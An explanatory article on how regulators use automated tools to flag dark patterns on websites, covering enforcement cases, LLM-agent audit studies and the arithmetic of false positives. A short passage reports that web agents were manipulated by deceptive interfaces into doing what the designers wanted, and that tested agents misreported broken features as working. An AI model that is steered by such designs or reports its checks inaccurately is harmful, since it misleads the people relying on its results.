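# Human Review of AI-Generated Reports in Regulatory Enforcement

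## How an automated report becomes a penalty

Regulators use software to scan websites for designs that may break consumer or data protection law. This produces an automated report, a document or record in which software lists ways that a person or business may have broken a rule. In human review, an official checks the report before the authority acts on it. The software makes mistakes, and an authority that acts on one may fine a business that has done nothing wrong.

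Countdown timers are a simple example. Software visits a shop's page, recognises a clock beside a discount and lists it as a suspected breach. Whether it is a breach depends on what happens when the clock reaches zero. In 2023 ACM, the Dutch consumer and competition authority, ran an automated check of thousands of online shops and found hundreds of timers. Dutch rules allow them if the deal ends with the countdown. In 41 cases, the offer stayed up or a new timer started with the same offer or a better one. ACM told those shops to stop. Britain also bans misleading timers, and its Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can fine a business up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking consumer law.

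A misleading timer is a dark pattern, also called deceptive design, which is an interface that misleads or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make. Other examples are pre-ticked boxes and subscriptions that are much harder to cancel than to start. Riefa and Rivas point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Protection*, a technical note for the United Nations' trade and development body, that the term has no agreed definition.

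Each suspected breach in an automated report is a flag, and a flag on conduct that is not a breach is a false positive. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If ACM had treated every timer as a breach, at best about one flag in five would have been correct. Recall is the share of real breaches that the software flags. The base rate is the share of all cases checked that are breaches, flagged or not.

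The European Commission (2023) and national authorities checked 399 online shops and found at least one of three dark patterns on 148 of them. According to the law firm Loyens & Loeff, 42 of the shops had fake countdown timers, a base rate of about 10.5%. Suppose a hypothetical tool flags 50 of the 399 shops for fake timers and is right about 35 of them. Its precision is 70% (35 of 50), its recall is 83% (35 of 42), and it wrongly flags 15 shops.

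### The seven phases

What happens to those 15 shops depends on what the authority does with the list. For *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law*, Rossi and Parkin (2026) interviewed nine practitioners in the European Union between January and April 2025: three from consumer protection agencies, three from data protection agencies, and one each from a business, a non-governmental organisation and a policy-making body. Partway through each 45- to 60-minute interview, the researchers gave an overview of three kinds of tool: public "wall of shame" sites, machine learning with fixed search rules, and tools that run on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots). Two researchers then coded the transcripts separately and compared their readings.

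Nine people is a small sample, and the researchers found them through personal contacts and referrals. The pool of such specialists is small too, though, and these nine cover the work from software development to legal enforcement. Rossi and Parkin pieced their accounts together into seven phases, which not every organisation goes through in full:

1. Prevention. Authorities publish guidelines, provide self-assessment tools or offer advice, so that businesses don't have to redesign a site after launch.
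2. Sweep. Officials or software gather pages from a market, sometimes from thousands of sites, to learn whether a suspected practice exists and how common it is.
3. Screening. Software compares the pages with a benchmark or with past cases and flags possible problems. People decide which to pursue, and complaints, press attention, company size and the authority's own priorities all affect the choice.
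4. Further information. Investigators go after what the page cannot show, such as who owns the site or how much stock the shop really has. They write to the business, get certified papers from the website registry or, in some investigations, turn up unannounced at the company's premises.
5. Establishing the violation. People match the facts to a particular provision of the law.
6. Action. Smaller businesses often get a letter and a chance to put things right, with a fine if they don't. Severe cases may skip the warning. Software can draft the letters.
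7. Follow-up. Some authorities and NGOs go back to see whether the business made the change and whether it lasted. "Maybe in one year they put back what they had before," the NGO interviewee said.

Software is used mostly in the sweep and in screening. It has very little part in establishing the violation, because that phase consists of legal assessment, which means judging whether an observed fact breaks a particular legal provision. One consumer protection official told Rossi and Parkin that with so many factors at play it "was not efficient" to build a system for this. The same official did not find the vocabulary of most academic detectors useful: "even the mentioning of a dark pattern doesn't mean anything to me." A tool that labels a page "false urgency" identifies a design, but someone still has to decide which article of which law the design breaks, and past court decisions are often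 too few or too unclear to settle that.

There are exceptions. Software can check whether a cookie banner has a "reject" button, and it can match a contract clause against clauses that courts have already ruled on. Lists of specific banned practices help with such checks, and the EU may get a longer one. The European Commission wants to ban ten dark patterns in a new Digital Fairness Act, according to Euronews' *KE chce zakazać 10 manipulacyjnych „ciemnych wzorców” online* (2026). As of 12 November 2026, the proposals still had to go through the European Parliament and the Council, according to PC Format's *Unia Europejska bierze się za aplikacje manipulujące użytkownikami* (2026). How much a ban would help software depends on its wording. If it prohibits "fake countdown timers", for example, someone would still have to find out whether a given timer is fake.

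### Why screening tolerates errors that a fine cannot

Rossi and Parkin report that accuracy is secondary during screening. This is partly because regulators have limited capacity. They "cannot fine 30,000 businesses even in 100 years", as one official put it, so most flags will never lead to a fine, however accurate they are, and at this stage the authority wants only a rough idea of where the problems are. The other reason is that a wrong flag at screening only takes up some of an official's time. If the same flag leads to a fine, a business loses money and reputation over something it did not do, and the authority may lose the case on appeal.

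Early errors are therefore acceptable if someone removes them before the end of the process, but this gets harder as the amount of material grows. The interviewee from the policy-making body said of automatically collected data that "you still need to analyse them one by one" before legal proceedings, and several others worried about tools that produce more than a small team can read. Rossi and Parkin similarly note that if investigative work moved into the sweep, software would gather the material but people would have to verify it, so one form of effort would replace another.

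The later phases start from the cases that screening flags. An investigator can dismiss a false positive but will probably never hear of a breach that the software missed, unless a consumer complains. An authority that worries about missed breaches will want its software to flag more cases, which improves recall but lowers precision and leaves later reviewers with more false positives to catch.

### Evidence that survives a court

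A business can challenge a fine in court, so the practitioners try to work out early what a judge would need to see. They want a good evidence record, meaning stored screenshots, page code, recordings and times that show what was on the page when the software checked it. One screenshot of a countdown timer proves only that the timer existed. To show that it was fake, the authority needs a recording that runs past zero or the code that restarts the timer. It also needs to know when the software made the recording and in which browser, because a cookie scan, for example, can give different results in another browser. One data protection official spoke of a "chain of proof" and a "bulletproof process" that businesses could not discredit.

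Rossi and Parkin checked nine detection tools from academic research against these demands. All nine would be useful in a sweep, but the data they collect usually has no timestamps, and only the four that focus on cookie banners look for legal violations as such. The developers of one cookie tool write that, because its results may include false positives, "one must inspect and confirm them manually" before a court or authority relies on them.

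Even an accurate recording of a web page may not show what shoppers saw, because some businesses block visits from government internet addresses or write code that software struggles to read. The recording also can't show whether a claim such as "Only two left" is true, because the proof is in the shop's stock system. One interviewee said that investigative software "can only be used as a hunch" until official papers back it up.

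Opinions on LLMs were mixed. Two of the nine praised their reasoning. A consumer protection official described a trial in which an LLM found more possible dark patterns on a set of websites than the staff had, which was "quite surprising"; the staff disagreed with some of its findings but thought many were worth pursuing. Others were warier. Interviewees reported hallucinations (statements about something the source does not contain) and one case in which a tool wrongly flagged information as missing. A data protection official found it hard to take LLM output "at face value", and several doubted whether courts would admit it. The interviews took place in early 2025 and the models have improved a lot since, so the complaints about accuracy may be out of date. Better models do not solve the stock problem, because no model can determine a shop's inventory from its product page.

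None of the nine thought that a legal process could rely on automated tools alone. They gave practical reasons, mainly accountability and the risk of losing a case, which are separate from any legal duty to have a person check.

### Two tools at the Polish consumer authority

UOKiK, Poland's Office of Competition and Consumer Protection, has used one tool for several years and began using a newer one in a real investigation in 2026. The older tool, ARBUZ, checks standard consumer contracts for unlawful clauses. It came out of a competition that UOKiK launched in 2021 and the National Information Processing Institute (OPI PIB) won. ARBUZ combines transformer models, the type of neural network also used in LLMs, with search methods, and it can generate documents as well as analyse them. UOKiK staff can use it to scan contracts before any consumer complains, and they make the final decision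 on whether to intervene.

ARBUZ has an easier task than a dark-pattern detector because an unlawful clause is itself the evidence and can be compared with earlier rulings. It still needs considerable supervision. *Deploying AI-based tools* (Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran, 2025), written by two UOKiK lawyers, lists "continuous human-led training and supervision" among the main challenges with ARBUZ and says that someone with relevant professional knowledge should verify the results of any such tool.

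The dark-pattern detector began as an EU-funded project in May 2023. UOKiK (2026) reports that staff analysed more than 300 websites, mainly shops, to find the most common dark patterns, then extracted the code behind them from 100 of the sites as training material. The authority also ran experiments that used eye-tracking and brain-activity measurement to see how people react to these designs. An early pilot used OpenAI's GPT-4 model. According to Doering-Szyrszeń and Szafran, people had to supervise the chatbot and correct its wrong observations. The lawyers also encountered another form of the stock problem, because source code gives little help in checking a page's claim that "18 users have purchased this product".

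In March 2026 UOKiK was still testing the finished tool and writing guidelines for its use. UOKiK's president, Tomasz Chróstny, said that AI would "neither replace nor take over our role". By late August the authority was using the detector to investigate seven bookmakers, according to Tupikova (2026) in *Poland's Consumer Watchdog Is Using AI to Hunt Dark Patterns*. Among other things, UOKiK is checking whether customers can find the button to resume betting more easily than the way to close an account. At that stage UOKiK had not found that any bookmaker had broken the law, according to the Polish trade site Interaktywnie in *UOKiK sprawdza siedmiu bukmacherów. Wykorzystuje narzędzie AI i szuka manipulacji w aplikacjach*. Five of the companies face possible fines of up to 10% of annual turnover, but MLex's *Polish bookmakers probed over dark patterns, barriers to gamblers quitting* (2026)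 ties those fines to allegedly unfair contract terms, which UOKiK is pursuing in separate proceedings. As of August, therefore, the detector had not yet contributed to a penalty.

### What a fine involves

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) provides the best recent example of a completed case with every step from sweep to fine on record. In April 2025 it gained the power to decide whether a business has broken consumer law without going to court. It reviewed more than 400 businesses in 19 sectors, and in November 2025 it opened investigations into eight and sent advisory letters to 100. The CMA did not mention AI when it announced the review or the fine that followed. The case is still relevant because it shows how much work it takes to get from noticing a suspicious page to penalising its owner.

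The AA, a British motoring company, runs two driving schools, AA and BSM. Their websites added a compulsory £3 booking fee to the price of lessons, and new customers saw the full price only on the final payment page. A two-hour package advertised at £70 came to £73. Software could easily detect that gap, but the CMA's *Final Infringement Notice* (2026) documents much more. Officials captured the booking journey page by page on 4 September 2025 and again on 1 December, after the company had changed the site. They used two formal notices to demand information about what the sites had shown and when. The company supplied the page for existing customers.

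The legal assessment is a separate part of the notice. The CMA had to establish, among other things, that the early pages counted as an "invitation to purchase", that the sites could have calculated the full price from the start, that lack of space was no excuse, and that the total was not already apparent from the context. It could have reached the opposite conclusion on any of these points for a different site with the same £3 gap. For example, a shop whose delivery charge depends on the customer's address may be unable to give a total on the first page.

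The CMA sent the AA its provisional findings on 6 March 2026 and got a reply a week later. On 15 April it fined the AA £4.2 million, its first fine for a breach of consumer law under the new powers, and ordered it to refund more than £760,000 to over 80,000 learner drivers, about £9 each on average. The maximum fine was £145 million, 10% of the AA group's £1.45 billion turnover. A year into the new regime, the CMA's *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026) reported 14 businesses under investigation, two settlements and £4.7 million in fines, with cases over false "time limited" offers still open.

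The fine was initially £7 million. The AA got 40% off for admitting the breach and settling early, and it gave up its right to appeal as part of the settlement. There is no sign that the finding against the AA was wrong. But CMA policy offers any business that settles a discount of up to 40%, and a business facing a mistaken finding might also decide that paying is cheaper than fighting. No court would then examine the evidence, and the authority's own officials would have been the last people able to catch the error.

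## How AI systems misread web pages

Software that searches websites for dark patterns has to load a page, save its screenshot and code, click through to the pages behind it, interpret what it finds, choose a label and write an explanation. It can make an error at any of these steps, but the official who reads the automated report sees only the error's result, which is either a false flag or a missing one.

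In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (March 2026), Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand used OpenAI's GPT-5 to build an agent, a program in which an LLM operates a web browser by itself. They sent it to the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people ask these companies for a copy of their data. The agent had to find out how to make this request, open the form and go through its fields without submitting it. It then had to report which of eight dark patterns it had met on the way, with the pages and clicks that led to each one.

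For comparison, a person in California worked through the same steps on 100 randomly chosen sites, recording the screen and commenting aloud. Annotators used the recordings to judge whether each design was less clear and simple than a consumer can reasonably expect and, if so, how it interfered with the request. Their answers became the reference labels for judging the agent.

### Loading and saving the page

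Some sites never load. Sun and colleagues began with 475 web addresses from California's register of data brokers and dropped 19 they could not reach. Other sites load for people but not for software, because they use CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep bots out) or limit how often one visitor can return. The researchers chose not to disguise their agent to get past these barriers, and an authority that runs such a tool faces the same choice.

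A page that loads normally but differs from the one shoppers see is harder to notice than a blocked page, which leaves an obvious gap in the evidence record. Location can change a page, which is why the person doing the manual check was in California. The browser can also change it. *PrivAudit* (2026), a system for auditing websites under the same Californian law, visited sites with plain Chrome and with add-ons such as uBlock Origin, which blocks ads, and Consent-O-Matic, which rejects cookies automatically. A screenshot from a visit with Consent-O-Matic might show no cookie banner, because the add-on has already responded to it.

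A search of the page's code can also miss something visible on the page. *PrivAudit* looked for cookie banners by searching for names that common banner products use, such as "onetrust-banner-sdk". A banner that a company built itself might use none of those names, so the researchers checked every homepage without a match by hand. Only 27% of the sites had a banner, so the researchers had to check most of the homepages this way.

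Screenshots show only what is visible at one moment, so they leave out whatever is inside a closed menu or a collapsed section of a privacy policy. The agent can open these, but only if it notices them. Sun and colleagues suggest that agents should expand everything on a page before judging it and then check that the code and the screenshot agree. Some PDFs contain text that the agent cannot extract or links that it cannot follow.

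### Getting through the site

In the data-broker study, the browser software's built-in completion signal marked 95% of the agent's runs as finished on the 100 annotated sites and 89% on the other 356. Some of these runs had stopped early, for example because the agent filled in part of a form and never pressed "next page". The researchers therefore made the agent report any obstacle, sort it into one of six categories and give evidence, and they counted every run with a reported obstacle as a failure. The completion rate fell to 87% on the annotated sites and 79% on the rest. These figures still depend on the agent's own reports, although pilot tests suggested that the reports were rarely wrong.

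Browser crashes, network trouble and timeouts caused 26.7% of the failures, and security barriers such as CAPTCHAs caused 25.8%. A better model would not have helped with either. In another 24.4% of failed runs, the agent reached the form but did not uncover all of its fields. It found no way to make a request in 10.1%, encountered a format it could not read in 7.8%, and produced faulty plans or output in 5.1%. A run cost about $0.52 on average, so an authority could afford to repeat the failed ones, though repeating them will not get the agent past a CAPTCHA.

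If a run stops early and nobody notices, the site looks cleaner than it is. The same failure can also harm a business, because an agent that can't open an account menu may report that the site offers no way to cancel when the button is in that menu. When the agent could not find out how to make a request, Sun and colleagues recorded a failed run rather than a dark pattern, because they could not tell whether the site had hidden the route or the agent had overlooked it. This rule probably excluded some of the worst sites from their results, but a tool that leads to fines needs it too.

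Dark patterns can also mislead AI agents. In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (December 2025) gave agents ordinary web tasks, such as buying flowers, on pages that contained dark patterns. On 600 artificial test pages, agents built on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Gemini 2.5 models did what the dark pattern's designer wanted in 71% to 79% of attempts, compared with 31% for people. Obstruction, such as making a subscription hard to cancel, worked on these agents at least 95% of the time. One agent recognised a question about data sharing as a deceptive double negative and still chose the wrong answer. An auditing agent has to get through the same kinds of pages, though it might do better than these agents, which were shopping and had not been warned about dark patterns.

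All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones navigate much better but still overlook problems on screens they have reached. *GUITAR-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) planted 95 faults in 20 web applications and asked agents to explore the applications and report whatever was broken. The faults are software bugs, not dark patterns, but finding them takes similar skills. An agent has to get to the right screen, trigger the problem and recognise that the result is wrong.

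Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 performed best when running in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It reached 90 of the 95 faults, triggered 79 and reported 69. The same model in a simpler set-up reported only 40, so knowing which model a tool uses is not enough to predict how well it will work. Five other models in the simple set-up reported between 6 and 26.

The agents missed many faults because they assumed the application was behaving correctly. One clicked on a contact named Alex John, landed in a chat with somebody else and typed "Hello Taylor!" Another tested a Roman numeral converter that turned 421 into CDXX, which is 420, and noted that it "works normally". The hardest faults were the eight that became visible only after the agent had left the screen where it triggered them. Claude Code found four of these, and no other set-up found more than two. The AA's late booking fee would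 pose a similar problem for software.

### Judging what is on the screen

Once the software has the right screen, it has to determine whether the design is a dark pattern. As Rossi and Parkin explained to their interviewees, older machine-learning tools compare a new screenshot with labelled examples. LLM-based tools apply written definitions to the screenshot instead.

Detectors wrongly flag some designs as dark patterns when they are only pushy. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026) describes a detector built around a crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically. In February 2026 it had a precision of 91% and a recall of 88%. Typical false positives were legitimate but assertive marketing pop-ups, cookie banners and welcome windows, which scored highly because they stood out or got in the user's way. An authority that relied on such scores would wrongly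 accuse some shops whose designs were only annoying. The dark patterns the detector missed were mostly several clicks deep, where the crawler did not reach.

LLMs can also change their answer from one screen to the next. In a separate test, Cuvin and colleagues gave four models the screenshot and text of each page that an agent visited and asked whether it contained a dark pattern, and which one. GPT-5 was right on 71% of the steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 61%, Gemini 2.5 Pro on 39% and GPT-4o on 32%. The models correctly identified a dark pattern at least once in 63% to 73% of the tasks, and GPT-4o had the highest score. Yet on most steps GPT-4o missed the dark pattern or chose the wrong category. A tool that judges a site from a single screenshot could therefore be right or wrong depending on which screen was captured.

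The test gives no figure for how often the models flag an honest page, which is a large gap for anyone interested in enforcement. The paper's experiments on protecting agents don't fill this gap. They rely on the assumption of a perfect detector, so their results are no evidence that detection works.

A detector's purpose also affects its errors. In *Don't Click That* (May 2026), Zhang, Hua and colleagues trained a model to check an agent's clicks and block those on deceptive elements. Training penalized approving a deceptive click ten times as heavily as blocking a legitimate one. That weighting suits a shopper, who loses little if the agent skips a harmless button. In enforcement, a wrong flag can lead to a fine, so an authority that borrowed the model would probably want to retrain it with a different weighting.

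### How the prompt changes the number of false positives

The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Sun and colleagues tried four prompts on the 100 annotated sites. The first contained the task, the definitions of the eight patterns and the output format. The second also told the model that it was an auditor evaluating how companies handle data requests. The third kept this role and added example scenarios for each pattern, explaining which expectation the design violated and how it harmed the user. The fourth spelled out the reasoning steps from the screen to the label and told the model to follow them.

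| Prompt | Precision | Recall | Wrong flags for every 100 real patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and definitions | 61.0% | 60.1% | 38 |
| + auditor role | 49.9% | 73.3% | 74 |
| + example scenarios | 79.9% | 74.0% | 19 |
| + step-by-step reasoning | 88.0% | 74.4% | 10 |

The last column can be calculated from the other two. With the first prompt, the agent finds about 60 of every 100 real patterns. Its precision is 61.0%, so it also makes about 38 wrong flags alongside those 60 correct ones.

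Telling the model that it was an auditor helped it find 13 more real patterns out of 100, but nearly doubled the wrong flags. The researchers attribute this to the role making the model quicker to conclude that a design fell short of reasonable expectations. This is plausible, because an auditor's job is to find faults and the prompt gave no guidance on telling a fault from an ordinary inconvenience. The size of the drop in precision is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 21.9 percentage points. Still, "you are an auditor" is probably one of the first things an authority would think to put in its prompt.

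The example scenarios cut wrong flags by about three quarters and left recall almost unchanged. The definitions alone had left a lot open to interpretation, and the scenarios gave the model cases to compare a design with. Step-by-step reasoning improved the results further, but not by a statistically significant amount.

The 88.0% figure may be too high for unfamiliar sites, because the researchers derived scenarios from the same 100 sites they used to test the agent. They had no human labels for the other 356 sites, so the agent's precision on them is unknown.

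### Patterns that spread over several pages

With the best prompt, the results still varied a lot between patterns:

| Pattern | What it means | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual prominence | Something distracting competes with the element the user needs | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Adding steps | The task takes more steps than necessary | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| Creating barriers | The site makes the task needlessly hard, for example by demanding excessive identification | 91.3% | 85.7% |
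| Feedforward ambiguity | A link or button does something other than what it promises | 94.1% | 76.2% |
| Information without context | Instructions are in a place where users would not look | 93.3% | 75.7% |
| Privacy mazes | Users have to piece the instructions together from several pages | 61.5% | 72.7% |
| Conflicting information | Two parts of the site contradict each other | 95.7% | 71.0% |
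| Hidden information | The site disguises relevant information or leaves it out where users expect it | 85.0% | 40.5% |

The agent did best when the pattern was evident from a single screen, as with an unnecessary form field. It missed about six in ten cases of hidden information, many of which involved disguised links or text inside expandable sections. When it flagged hidden information, it was usually right.

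Privacy mazes had the opposite problem, with nearly four in ten of those flags wrong. To recognise a maze, the agent has to retain the content of each page and then judge whether the whole was confusing enough to count. Sun and colleagues suspect that it loses details because a long session can force the software to compress or summarise earlier pages, but they did not test this directly. They propose having the agent keep a structured list of facts, such as the ways to submit a request and the documents each one requires, and judge from that.

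These figures cover only completed runs. If dark patterns are equally common on the sites where the agent failed, its recall across all 100 sites would be about 65% (87% of 74.4%). Recall could be lower if dark patterns are more common on those sites, which is possible because a site that is hard for software to get through may be hard for people too.

### When people disagree about the label

All these percentages measure agreement with the annotators, who did not always agree with each other. On the first 20 sites, two annotators working separately reached a Cohen's kappa of 51.9%. Kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

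kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each see a certain pattern on 30% of the sites, they would agree 58% of the time by chance alone (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). A kappa of 51.9% would then mean that they agree on about 80% of the sites. The real annotators discussed their differences and labelled another 20 sites, and kappa rose to 73.7%. In the same example, that would mean agreeing on about 89% of the sites. One annotator then labelled the remaining 60 sites alone.

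With its best prompt, the agent's judgements differed from the reference labels 13.3% of the time. That is not much more than one in nine, so another trained annotator may have agreed with some of its "errors". For example, a data broker must avoid sending someone's file to a stranger, but people can reasonably disagree about whether asking for a passport as identification goes too far.

Specialists disagree as well. *DeceptiLens* (Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues, June 2025) tested a tool that uses GPT-4o to judge single screenshots. The tool looks for one specified pattern at a time, using definitions and examples retrieved from two research papers. Fourteen academic experts on dark patterns answered the same yes-or-no questions, with three experts per screenshot. All three agreed on only 71.62% of the screenshots. One dispute was about an advertisement without a clearly visible label. Two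 of the three experts did not consider it a dark pattern, and one remarked that its contrast with the rest of the page was enough to distinguish it.

The published percentages correspond to 53 screenshots on which the experts were unanimous and 21 on which they split two to one. The tool matched the experts on 47 of the 53 (89%) but sided with the majority on only 12 of the 21 (57%), which is not much better than chance. The paper also reports an overall accuracy of 90.54%, but overall accuracy cannot be higher than the accuracy on both groups. The counts give 59 out of 74, or about 80%.

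Kocyigit and colleagues emphasise that the tool's recall was 100% where the experts were unanimous, as it caught all 38 of the dark patterns in that group. But it also flagged six of the other 15 screenshots, which all three experts had cleared, and this is more worrying for enforcement. The sample is small, so the true false-positive rate could be well above or below 40%, but these were cases that people found easy.

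Old labels can also mislead a tool. One screenshot in the test came from a well-known 2019 study, which listed it as an example of hidden costs. The tool's classification matched the study's, but the experts did not consider the screenshot a dark pattern.

A reviewer who disagrees with a flag should work out whether the disagreement is about fact or law. If the report lists a box as pre-ticked and the screenshot shows it empty, the report is wrong. But when the report flags a request for a passport as excessive, the question belongs in the legal assessment because more screenshots will not settle it.

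### Explanations for right and wrong flags

Most newer tools give reasons for their flags, which should make checking easier. Sun and colleagues found that 98.5% of their agent's explanations cited evidence from the recorded session and connected it to the right kind of harm. But they checked the explanations only where the agent had correctly identified a dark pattern, so the figure does not cover its reasons for false positives, which are the ones that could mislead a reviewer.

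The experts in the GPT-4o study rated explanations without this restriction. On a five-point scale, the median score was 5 for clarity and correctness, and 4 for completeness and how easily a reader could verify them. Their comments were more critical than their scores. In a couple of cases the explanation did not match the screenshot, and one expert pointed out that "the checkbox is not preticked". Others noticed contradictions between the features the tool listed and its conclusion.

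Some explanations were too vague to be wrong. One expert said the phrase "may make users feel" was "so carefully phrased that it might always be true". Almost any sales technique may make someone feel something, so a reader cannot use such a sentence to tell a dark pattern from ordinary advertising. A reviewer can test for this vagueness by asking what the page would have to look like for the explanation to be false.

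### What the page cannot show

Several experts objected that the tool drew conclusions no screenshot could support. It sometimes concluded from a single screenshot that a countdown timer was fake, and one expert complained that "the fact that the information is false is taken for granted". The tool's explanations for countdown timers and limited-time offers scored 3 out of 5 for verifiability, the lowest of any category, though each category had very few ratings.

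How much evidence a flag needs depends on the claim. A single good screenshot can prove that a box was pre-ticked or that the "accept" button was larger than the "reject" button. Proving that a fee appeared late or that a timer restarted takes more than one capture. Other claims can't be established by any number of visits because they depend on facts outside the website, such as whether a testimonial came from a real customer or whether a company needs a passport scan to prevent fraud.

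If a page says "only two left", repeated visits can give an investigator a reason to ask questions. When the message stays the same for three weeks on a popular product, the shop may be inventing the number or restocking in small batches. Occasionally the page's code is strong evidence by itself. If a script picks the number at random each time the page loads, the number has no connection with the stock.

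An automated report should include only what the software could observe. Software can observe that "the page displayed 'only two left' at 14:05 on 3 March", and a reviewer can check this against the evidence record. "The page displayed a false stock message" adds a claim about how much stock was in the warehouse. Sun and colleagues similarly recommend that agents separate observations from judgements and mark borderline cases as uncertain, although their own agent had to answer yes or no.

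## Misclassification and the number of wrong flags

An automated report can go wrong in three ways even when the software checks the right page. The software may mislabel a design, correctly label a design that turns out to be lawful, or miss a breach. Wrong labels and missed breaches are misclassifications. A correct label on a lawful design is not a misclassification, but it produces a false positive if the report lists the design as a suspected breach.

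Suppose a shop runs a one-day sale with a countdown timer and raises the price when the timer reaches zero. If the software flags the timer, the type of mistake depends on how specific its label is. The label "fake countdown timer" would be wrong, while "countdown timer" would be accurate but the flag would still be a mistake because the timer is lawful.

Labeling an identity check can require a legal judgment about whether the check is necessary. Suppose a data broker asks for a passport because impostors have tried to obtain other people's files. If the agent that Sun and colleagues built flags this as "creating barriers", it has detected the passport field correctly but applied the wrong label, because the check is necessary. The label "asks for government ID" would have been correct and would have left the question of necessity to the legal assessment.

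Checking a cookie banner for a "reject" button can lead to all three mistakes. A tool that searches for the word "reject" will wrongly flag a banner whose button reads "Continue without accepting". It may correctly report that another site has no such button, but this isn't a violation if the site sets only strictly necessary cookies, which don't require consent under EU law. A tool that counts a "Manage settings" link as a way to refuse may pass a banner that breaks the rules.

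A single wrong label can count as two errors. Sun and colleagues describe a privacy policy that invites requests "via email or webform" but gives no email address. This is either conflicting information or hidden information, depending on whether the address appears elsewhere in the policy. An agent that picks the wrong label makes a false flag and misses a real pattern, even though it is right that the site obstructs its users. Some wrong flags therefore involve businesses that are doing something else wrong.

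A correctly labelled design may also be lawful. Sun and colleagues present their results as descriptions of interfaces, not as findings that a company broke the law. If half of the correctly labelled designs were unlawful, then at a precision of 88%, about 44% of the flags would point to a breach.

### From error rates to wrong flags

To predict how many flags will be wrong, an authority needs the tool's false-positive rate, which is the share of cases without the pattern that the software flags anyway. This is different from the share of flags that are wrong. A tool can flag very few innocent sites and still produce mostly wrong flags, if nearly all the sites it checks are innocent. The formula is:

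precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ [recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

Sun and colleagues do not give a false-positive rate, but their other figures are enough to calculate it. Each check looked for one pattern on one site. With the best prompt, the agent had 88.0% precision and 74.4% recall, and it answered 86.7% of checks correctly. For every 100 real patterns, it found 74.4 and missed 25.6. At 88.0% precision, 74.4 correct flags come with 10.1 wrong ones, which makes 35.7 mistakes in all. Mistakes were 13.3% of all checks, so there were about 269 checks for every 100 real patterns, a base rate of 37%. The pattern was absent in the other 169 checks, and 10.1 wrong flags out of 169 is a false-positive rate of 6%.

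A base rate of 37% is very high. The table shows the results of 10,000 checks if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same while the patterns become rarer. The second row uses the base rate for fake countdown timers in the European Commission's sweep.

| Base rate | Breaches caught | Breaches missed | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 2,753 | 947 | 378 | 88% |
| 10.5% | 781 | 269 | 537 | 59% |
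| 5% | 372 | 128 | 570 | 39% |
| 1% | 74 | 26 | 594 | 11% |

For simplicity, the table treats every real pattern as a breach. The number of wrong flags rises only slightly from row to row, but the number of correct flags falls sharply. At a base rate of 5%, most flags are wrong before review, even though the software's error rates are the same as at 37%. To keep its precision at 88%, the software would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. False matches are a problem in passenger screening for the same reason, since almost every passenger is innocent.

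The calculation assumes that the error rates for data brokers also apply to another market, which may not be true. A tool may make fewer mistakes on simple shop pages that contain nothing resembling a dark pattern, but more in a market where accurate countdown timers and low-stock messages are common, because these look just like false ones.

The agent's false-positive rate also differs between patterns. By the same method, it was about 15% for privacy mazes and 2% for conflicting information. At a base rate of 5%, about 20% of the flags for privacy mazes would be right, and 68% of those for conflicting information. The 68% is uncertain because the published percentages imply that the agent made only one wrong flag of that type. An authority that knows only the pooled precision can't tell which flags are more likely to be wrong.

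### Why the number of flags is a poor measure of prevalence

Counting the flags from a sweep usually gives a wrong estimate of how common a practice is, because the count includes wrong flags and leaves out missed breaches, and these errors rarely cancel out.

Sun and colleagues report that hidden information was present in 21.1% of cases in their annotated sample, but their accuracy figures imply a rate of about 45%. For every 100 cases with hidden information, the agent found 40.5 and missed 59.5. It also raised 7.1 wrong flags, for a total of 66.6 mistakes. Mistakes were 30.1% of the checks for this pattern, so there were about 221 checks for every 100 real cases, which gives the rate of 45%.

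The published column has the heading "Ground Truth", but it seems to contain the agent's flags and not the annotators' labels. The same calculation for all eight patterns supports this:

| Pattern | Published "ground truth" | Flagged by the agent | Present according to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | 21.1% | 22% | 45% |
| Conflicting information | 26.1% | 26% | 35% |
| Feedforward ambiguity | 37.8% | 37% | 46% |
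| Information without context | 33.7% | 34% | 42% |
| Creating barriers | 55.6% | 55% | 59% |
| Adding steps | 24.1% | 24% | 25% |
| Visual prominence | 27.8% | 27% | 23% |
| Privacy mazes | 26.8% | 30% | 25% |

The last two columns are reconstructed from the published accuracy, precision and recall. Except for privacy mazes, the published figure is within a percentage point of the share of brokers the agent flagged. A reader of the paper would conclude that one data broker in five hides information, when the share is closer to one in two.

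The agent also flagged hidden information on 21.1% of the completed sites outside the annotated sample. If its error rates were the same there, the true figure is again about twice as high. An authority can correct its own counts in this way:

real share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

At the pooled error rates, the flag rate understates how common a pattern is if it is present in more than about 19% of cases, and overstates it if the pattern is rarer. At a base rate of 1%, the agent would flag 6.7% of cases, so an authority that published this number as the prevalence would report that about one shop in 15 uses a practice when only one in 100 does.

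### Copyright takedown notices

There are few figures on how often flags are wrong in practice in web enforcement, but copyright enforcement has been automated for much longer. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, copyright holders can ask an online service to take down material, and the service is expected to act quickly without waiting for a court. Large copyright holders use software to find suspected copies and send the requests.

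*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) used a random sample from more than 108 million takedown requests sent over six months, mostly about Google's web search. Law students checked the sample by hand. All the sampled requests appeared to be automated, and nearly 30% were of questionable validity. In one request in 25, the material did not match the work that the sender said it copied, which is the copyright equivalent of a wrong label. One in 14 raised a question of fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without permission, so those requests may have been unjustified even if they identified the copy correctly.

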